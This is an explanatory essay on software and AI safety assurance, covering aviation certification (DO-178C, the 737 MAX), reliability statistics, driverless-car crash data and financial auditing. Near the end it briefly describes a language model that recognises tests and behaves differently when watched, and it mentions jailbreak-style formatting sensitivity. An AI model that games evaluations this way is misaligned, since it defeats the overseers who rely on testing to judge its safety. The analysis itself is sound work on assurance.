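None of this work measures how often the software fails. Level A approval does not show that a program fails at most once in a billion hours, and testing could not show this in any practical length of time. The target determines which failures need the strictest process, and the regulator accepts evidence of that process in place of a measured rate. This is quantified process assurance, in which a numerical risk target sets how rigorous the process must be and someone checks that the developers followed it.

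According to the FAA, engineers can find the design mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but a complex system has too many possible states for this, so manufacturers may use development assurance instead.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system, and that statistical tests then check whether the system meets it. They cite aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical thresholds. That is roughly right for the broken parts in the landing example but wrong for software, because the aviation regime has no such test for software. Their proposal therefore differs from aviation's method and would need its own justification.

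The figure of one in a billion flight hours came from a rough calculation about Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

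Rushby describes another way to derive the same figure, starting from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Some modern types have thousands of aircraft. If each aircraft in a fleet of 5,000 flew the same hours, and each of 100 possible failures occurred at exactly the maximum allowed rate, the fleet would suffer about 50 catastrophes. The FAA keeps its figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and does not treat them as goals or expectations for accident rates.

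The rest of the regime took about half a century to build. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, because designers were adding more systems that an aircraft could not safely fly without. Under its circular that year, *AC 25.1309-1*, calculations were to supplement the judgement of the agency's pilots and engineers, not replace it. RTCA published the first DO-178 that same year, as a set of best practices. The 1985 edition had three levels, the 1992 edition (DO-178B) had five, and DO-178C followed in 2012. Committees of manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties agreed on each edition by consensus, drawing on accident investigations. The FAA did not add the "hazardous" class to its rule until August 2024, though British officials had used it for Concorde.

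### Does a stricter process make failures rarer?

Rushby calls the link between failure targets and levels a conundrum. The targets concern how often something fails, but the objectives concern whether the software is correct, and higher levels only require more evidence of correctness. It is not obvious why more evidence should make failures rarer.

Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood gave the best answer he found. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without mistakes never fails, however long it runs. More checking makes a program more likely to be free of mistakes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program contains a dangerous mistake, and that a program with such a mistake would fail once in a million hours. The overall chance of failure in any given hour is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion. On this view, extra work at level A lowers the chance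 that the program contains a dangerous mistake. Nobody has good data for that chance, so the calculation shows only how the inference could be sound.

The other evidence is the safety record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and that no one had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to a software failure. Daniels, who works in the industry, found this "comforting and surprising". He could find no public data on how many defects remained in level A software, or on whether the levels differed.

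In one study that Daniels cites, Andy German used automatic code analysis on software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and found no significant difference in anomalies between levels A and B. This is limited evidence against the levels, because A and B share nearly all their objectives and an anomaly in the code may never cause a failure. A comparison of levels A and D would be more informative. Daniels proposed one in which teams would take existing open-source software through each level in turn and count the defects they found for the effort spent.

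The good record may also have other causes. Rushby points to the small number of experienced companies, their safety culture and the slow pace of change in aircraft design, and worries that outsourcing is weakening some of these. Daniels suspects that pilots have recovered from more failures than people realise. If they are right, another industry could adopt all 71 objectives and get a worse result.

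DO-178C also lacks the written argument that a safety case would supply. Its committees presumably had one in mind when they chose the objectives, but they didn't record it, so companies that want to drop an objective or replace it with a newer technique can't easily tell what they would lose. Someone who thought MC/DC was only a way to test thoroughly might replace it and lose the detailed requirements that it also forces developers to write. Rushby complained in *Scientific Certification* that developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, so "we'll show how hard we've tried", and that they just try harder for really critical components.

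The record is good evidence that the whole regime, including its people and habits, works in aviation. It is much weaker evidence on whether moving software from level B to level A cuts its failure rate a hundredfold, as the targets seem to imply.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough staff to do all the checking of developers' work itself, so it authorises employees of the manufacturers to act on its behalf. Rushby admitted that this could look like a fox guarding the henhouse, but he also gave the argument that these employees know their own systems better than an outsider could, and that there are far more of them. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA had authorised the company as an organisation, and Boeing selected and managed the employees who represented the regulator.

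The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, false readings also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

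The most important mistake came at the first step of the process, when Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and conflicting alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several apparent emergencies.

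That classification determined the requirements MCAS had to meet. The allowed probability of a major failure is 10,000 times higher than that of a catastrophic one. The rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so MCAS could rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. More tests of the code would not have helped, because the code did what Boeing had specified.

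The FAA was also badly placed to notice the error. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this and did not report it. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about how MCAS worked.

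U.S. regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, protects those employees from pressure by their employers, and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail.

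The FAA's 2024 guidance implements the section of the act on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a failure should verify that they will notice it and can act in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. The FAA still thinks nobody can usefully assign a probability to pilot error, so part of the hazard assessment still depends on judgement.

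### Has certified software ever caused a crash?

Levy and Perl repeat the common claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. After the 737 MAX crashes, this is defensible only if "failure" means that a program departed from its requirements. Those crashes killed 346 people, but MCAS, the flight-control software involved, followed its requirements. DO-178C is meant to ensure that software does what engineers specified. The hazard assessment and the wider design process have to establish whether the specification is safe.

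Accidents of this kind had happened before. Four years before the first MAX crash, Daniels pointed out that in most of the computer-related incidents in one large collection, the software had correctly implemented requirements that turned out to be unsafe. One example was the Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993, killing two people.

Certified software has also malfunctioned in flight. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* describes a 2005 Malaysia Airlines flight on which a software error let a Boeing 777 use data from a sensor that had already failed. The aircraft made manoeuvres that nobody had commanded. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, so the flight does not count against the no-crash record.

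### Why neural networks don't fit

Tracing works because someone wrote the program's behaviour down, line by line. Now suppose the automatic landing system uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway. Researchers are studying such systems, and *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes an FAA report on landing guidance from a single camera. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data determines the behaviour of such a system much more than instructions do.

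The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's output for an image depends on millions of parameters, which training has adjusted to fit example images. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that engineers therefore cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code. Engineers also can't identify the parameters that recognise a runway in rain, and it is hard to write a complete requirement for what a runway looks like.

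Structural coverage also stops being informative. A single photograph can make the program run nearly every line, so developers could report almost full statement coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about how the program will handle the next photograph. Gariel and colleagues add that a tiny change to an image can sometimes change the network's answer completely.

### Learning assurance and safety nets

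EASA's main answer is learning assurance, which applies the same discipline to the data and the training. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V in the middle, which makes a W. Developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represents them. They train the network and verify it, then verify it again once it runs on the aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists what EASA wants to see, including a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new data and evidence that the network stays stable in rare conditions.

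Traces then run from requirements to datasets, and from datasets to a particular trained network. Gariel and colleagues also propose keeping a separate certification dataset, ideally collected by an independent party, that the developers never use for training. These steps make a network's development open to inspection, but they don't explain why each part of the network is there, as tracing does for conventional software.

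Another proposal, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024), is to add a monitor that checks the network and switches to a simpler backup when it detects a possible problem. Engineers can develop the backup under existing standards. The switch is the hard part, because the monitor has to detect a bad output while there is still time to act, and there is little time when an aircraft is 10 metres above the runway.

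Christensen and colleagues test a stricter arrangement on simplified versions of ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the right advice for each situation in advance, but even a heavily reduced table of that advice takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but introduces some errors. Christensen and colleagues checked the network against every entry in the table and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In their best designs, the network got at least 97% of entries right. Together, the network and the stored corrections matched the whole table and took up almost a thousand times less space for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

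That guarantee is a much stronger result than a good test score, but it requires a complete table of right answers, and no such table exists for photographs of runways. The guarantee also covers only the points in the table, not the positions between them, and the full system's tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study.

Christensen and colleagues review earlier work in which developers have so far shown that some machine-learning systems, including one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional processes up to level C. They judge the standard methods insufficient at levels A and B, where an automatic landing system would fall.

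### Where the new rules stand in late 2026

The rules for machine learning in aircraft are still drafts. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much the system leaves to people, from assistance (level 1) through cooperation (level 2) to advanced automation (level 3). Its March 2024 guidance covered levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA proposed extending the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August.

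EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it published a first formal proposal, on the trustworthiness of AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists only the first proposal.

The closest thing to a DO-178C for machine learning is a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The committee formed in 2019 and began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a study of why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for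 publication. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027. Once the standard is published, regulators will still have to decide whether to accept it as a way to meet their rules, as they did with DO-178C.

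## Measured failure rates: safety integrity levels and driverless cars

Aviation regulators accept a strict process because nobody can measure whether flight software meets its failure target. The main equivalent standard for other industries is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, which covers protective systems built from electronics and software. It applies to single protective actions, called safety functions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a chemical reactor's safety function, which opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling when the vessel gets too hot.

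Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much risk it has to remove. Each level allows a range of failure rates. The rate is measured per demand for a function that acts only in an emergency, and per hour for one that works continuously. The last two columns of the table use Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for how long a system would have to run without a failure before engineers could be 95% confident that it meets the looser end of the range.

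| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour | Clean demands needed | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

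For hardware, the failure-rate range is a real requirement. Engineers know from past use how often valves, sensors and chips break, so they can calculate a failure rate for the whole function and compare it with the range. The standard also limits which level they can claim for a design without backup parts. A single channel is often enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 hardware has to keep working after any single fault.

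For software, the level determines which development methods the standard recommends. For writing requirements, for example, it recommends formal (mathematical) methods at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Developers don't have to demonstrate that the software meets the target failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an "apparent oddity", because the software inherits that target from the safety function it belongs to. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although another part describes showing ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult. In practice, the software side of IEC 61508 is process assurance, much like DO-178C.

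### How many tests a failure rate needs

The testing figures in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be so large that a system this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 trials, the tester needs about 3,000 clean trials, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000. For aviation's one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, the tester needs about 3 billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6.

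The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular system is good enough, but that chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

Allowing one failure makes the test much longer. If the tester decides this in advance, the chance of a bad system passing is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and reducing that to 5% takes about 4.74/p trials. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, that is about 4,740 trials, 58% more than when no failures are allowed. The tester can't plan for 3,000 trials and extend to 4,740 only if a failure occurs, because that gives a bad system a second chance to pass and raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

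All of this also assumes that nobody repairs the fault. If the developers repair it, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 showed that this burden cannot easily be avoided. In the first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

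Butler and Finelli then checked whether debugging offers a shortcut. Reliability growth models predict a repaired program's failure rate from the failures that testers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. They extended that trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

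They found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 16 days. This is why targets per demand are much easier to test than targets per hour. A tester can simulate 30,000 reactor emergencies, provided the simulations resemble real ones, but can't speed up testing in the same way for a flight computer that takes in ten or more readings a second.

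Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They showed that if someone knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is only 50:50. (Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of over 100,000 years comes from this rule, and is lower than 342,000 because it gives only even odds.) Debugging data from a military-style command and control system showed the same diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

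Their paper also shows a limit of process assurance. Suppose a development method has produced n systems that all met their targets. For someone who started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next system will also meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. That is far too high for a system on which many lives depend, and few methods have even that much evidence behind them. Littlewood and Strigini still thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers apply them to everything else. They wanted people to admit that no one could yet show that complex software met the highest targets.

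### What prior evidence buys

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. But the standard method needs a complete prior distribution, a curve giving the probability of every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a curve in detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the curve's shape.

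With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to make one limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this system meets its design goal". A theorem then identifies which of the curves that fit this statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The aim is to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse. The manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than that, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this goal. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief is all on the car being only just worse than a human driver, because that is hardest to detect by testing.

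The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Miles without a death therefore need to multiply the odds by only 19/9, or about 2.1. This takes about 0.75/p miles instead of 3/p, or 69 million miles instead of the 275 million given by the ordinary calculation. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Prior evidence can thus cut the testing by three quarters, but an assessor who starts out sceptical needs more miles than one who ignores prior evidence.

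By the same theorem, one death raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the worst case must now include the possibility that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, which would make a death strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

The argument depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that good conventional assurance multiplies the value of failure-free operation as evidence by about ten. They also propose building confidence year by year. If the few copies in service during the first year will run for a combined 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to start, and each year's failure-free record then supports a larger fleet the next year. But they warn that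 AI may not qualify for this method, because the initial confidence has to come from understanding why a system works, and engineers don't have that understanding of a neural network.

### What driverless fleets have shown

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the figure of 275 million miles in 2016. At the time it seemed to rule out proving safety by driving, since 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

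Driving that distance doesn't complete RAND's test, which also requires an unchanged vehicle and no deaths. At the 2013 human rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so the data on deaths alone is still limited. Researchers using fleet data have got around the problem RAND described mainly by measuring crashes and injuries, which are far more common and so take much less driving to measure.

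In an early study covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Their peer-reviewed follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. It also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

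Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is especially useful. IIHS announced the findings in July in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Developers have to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

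Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Based on 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6, so chance can't explain the gap. The results vary widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

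The human figures can be criticized for including many old cars without modern safety equipment, but a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared Waymo with drivers of the latest models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest models.

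Together these studies make a strong case that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the streets where they operate, which Quartz (2026) notes are mapped city roads. Catastrophic crashes are too rare for the data to settle much about them. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about half a death in the 50 million miles the IIHS study covers, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a better than even chance of killing nobody.

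The results also apply only to one company's system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A short test can show that a system is unsafe, but proving that one is safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

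Regulators and developers also need to decide before a car has driven those miles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, deals with this by requiring a safety case rather than a minimum mileage. Test results, simulations and road miles are evidence for particular claims in the safety case, and the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car detects pedestrians at dusk from at least 50 metres. The developer could count late detections on the road, and a count above the threshold would show that the claim is false, even if no one had been hit. The developer would then find errors in the safety case sooner than by waiting for crashes. Waymo similarly uses its safety case to decide whether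 a vehicle is ready, and treats its crash data as retrospective validation.

### A 2026 proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the failure limits for AI and the range of disturbances that a system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which also accepts a certain number of accidents. The developer would then test the system by sampling.

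For a system that recognises pedestrians, the test works like this:

1. Choose random images in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly disturbed copies of each image and run them through the network.
3. For each copy, record how confident the network was in its strongest wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, after a mathematical transformation if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
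5. Average the estimates over all the images, add a margin for sampling error, and issue the certificate only if the total is below the limit.

The procedure is attractive because the tester doesn't need to see inside the model, anyone with access can repeat the test, and a significant update requires a new test. Its estimates have also been accurate where someone could check them. On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, they came within 1% of the exact answer in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

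This method needs an impractical number of test images when the failure limit is very low. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They offer it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. For the margin in step 5 they use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3/t² images for a margin of t with 99% confidence. A limit of one failure in a billion images would be much easier to meet than one in a billion hours, but testing for it would still take 2.3 billion billion images, even if the network never failed. At a million images a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious, but they don't calculate how many images it would require here. For a limit of one in 1,000, the formula gives 2.3 million images, which a developer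 could manage.

The bell curve in step 4 is meant to let the tester estimate how often rare failures happen without seeing any. But a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand copies contains nothing that far out, so the tester has to assume that the curve keeps its shape there. With language models, the scores often don't fit the curve at all when the disturbances are typing errors. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

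A more basic limitation is that step 1 uses only images that the network already gets right, so the test measures whether small disturbances change a correct answer. It leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph. The certificate therefore describes robustness, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a measure of how often the car fails to brake.

### Why the arithmetic fails for general-purpose AI

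All of these methods, from the 3/p rule onwards, assume that the tests resemble future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in future use must have exactly the same distribution, not just a similar one. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a rare combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. A customer whose inputs match the historical record except for that combination will see failures that there was no sign of in the record. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working properly.

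No one can write down the distribution of a chatbot's future uses, because users keep inventing new ones. Some users also look for failures on purpose. A fault that random testing would find once in a million conversations can turn up every day once somebody has posted online how to trigger it. Even small changes in formatting can alter a model's response. Levy and Perl cite research in which such changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

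The assumption that trials are independent is just as doubtful. If a tester writes 30 questions and rephrases each 100 times, the test appears to contain 3,000 trials. But if the model tends to treat all versions of a question alike, the tester learns little more than 30 trials would show. Thirty trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 10, not one in 1,000. Failures in use are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that differences between human operators give some protection against all of them failing in the same way at once.

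Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles a manufacturer needs to support the same claim if it releases a new version after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original 69 million, because the assessor now has weaker grounds for confidence than at the start. AI developers change their models far too often to gather comparable evidence for each version, and they rarely know whether a change has made some unusual behaviour worse.

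The last assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This is so natural for a valve that engineers don't bother to state it, but METR warned that it may not hold for language models. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and recognises every test. More testing can reduce every other kind of doubt, but such a model would pass every time, so no number of clean tests can bring that 1% down.

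### Narrower claims and repeated measurement

One response is to make a narrower claim. A company could take 3,000 random conversations from last month's use of its customer-service chatbot and have reviewers look for dangerous medical advice. If the reviewers found none, and could be relied on to recognise it, the company could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of that month's conversations contained any. Because the sample comes from real use, the company doesn't have to guess the distribution of conversations, and the model is less likely to treat them as a test. The claim doesn't cover next month's users or the next version of the model, and it is no use for harms that must not happen even once.

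Limiting where a system operates can also help. Lohn's example is keeping driverless cars to sunny, dry places. Zhao and colleagues note that farm or factory vehicles in closed areas may have to meet only modest targets. To support a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, an assessor with strong prior evidence would need fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure.

Another reply is to keep measuring after release. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate a network's failure rate by combining how often each kind of input occurs in use with how often the network gets that kind wrong. They recommend monitoring both after release so that the estimate reflects changes in the users. This suits frequent and fairly minor failures, such as a wrong answer that a customer can correct, but monitoring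 may provide no useful data about a rare disaster until one happens.

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not trust the AI so much. They would surround it with conventionally assured guards and rest the most demanding claims on those, as in the aviation proposal for a monitor and a simpler backup. Evidence from this approach could also justify the 90% confidence in Zhao and colleagues' example. The approach works best when a guard can detect a problem by simple means, such as a temperature reading. A guard for a driverless car has to detect other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning too.

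## Financial auditing, and who should oversee AI auditors

Outsiders want to know whether an AI developer follows its own safety policy, protects its models from theft and reports its test results honestly, as well as how often its systems fail. Financial auditors have checked similar claims for more than a century. They can't recheck every transaction in a large company's accounts, so they test a sample and give a conclusion that investors and lenders can use. Many proposals for AI auditing draw on their methods and on the rules that the US Congress imposed on auditors in 2002, after one of the largest audit firms had approved Enron's misleading accounts.

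### How an auditor reaches an opinion

An auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting standards and reports whether they are correct in all material respects. An error is material if it could reasonably change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of the year's profit before tax, which is $1 million for a company that earned $20 million. Smaller errors can also be material, such as one that turns a loss into a profit.

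The auditor also tests the company's controls, the procedures it uses to catch its own mistakes. For example, a company might forbid staff to send an invoice until the warehouse has recorded a shipment. The auditor picks some invoices and looks for the matching shipping records. If the control works, the auditor can do fewer checks on the figures themselves.

Suppose this company's customers owe it $50 million, and the auditor wants to know whether any of the invoices are fake. One standard method is to pick individual dollars at random from the total, find the invoice each dollar belongs to, and ask the customer to confirm it. If $1 million of the total is fake, each pick has a 2% chance of landing on a fake invoice. By the 3/p rule, if 150 picks all land on real invoices, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that less than $1 million is fake.

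Good controls reduce the number of picks an auditor needs. If the auditor judges that the shipping control would stop a fraud of this size half the time, a 10% chance of missing it in the sample is acceptable, because the chance that both miss it is again 5% (0.5 × 0.1). The auditor needs only 115 picks for that. But a finance director who invents invoices may be able to invent shipping records too, in which case the control would not stop the fraud.

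An audit aims for reasonable assurance, which international auditing standards describe as high but not absolute. With 150 picks, the auditor would miss a $1 million fraud about one time in 20 and a $300,000 fraud about 40% of the time. The auditor accepts the second risk because $300,000 is below the materiality threshold. These rates hold only if the auditor can recognise a fake invoice, but a customer who is part of the fraud will confirm that the invoice is real.

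Limited assurance is weaker because the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together, and does much less checking of the underlying records. The accountant concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Listed American companies get a review of this kind for their quarterly accounts and a full audit once a year.

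Sampling and tests of controls should work for auditing AI developers too. An auditor could pick 60 past model updates at random and check whether each went through the safety tests that the company's policy requires. If all 60 did, the auditor could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates had skipped them. Materiality is harder to transfer. Errors in accounts add up in dollars, so investors can ignore the small ones, but a single skipped safety test might have revealed a dangerous flaw. AI auditors also have no agreed equivalent of accounting standards for judging developers.

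Another difference is that a company's annual accounts describe a year that has already ended, while AI systems keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some run by its finance chief. In November 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had approved the accounts every year.

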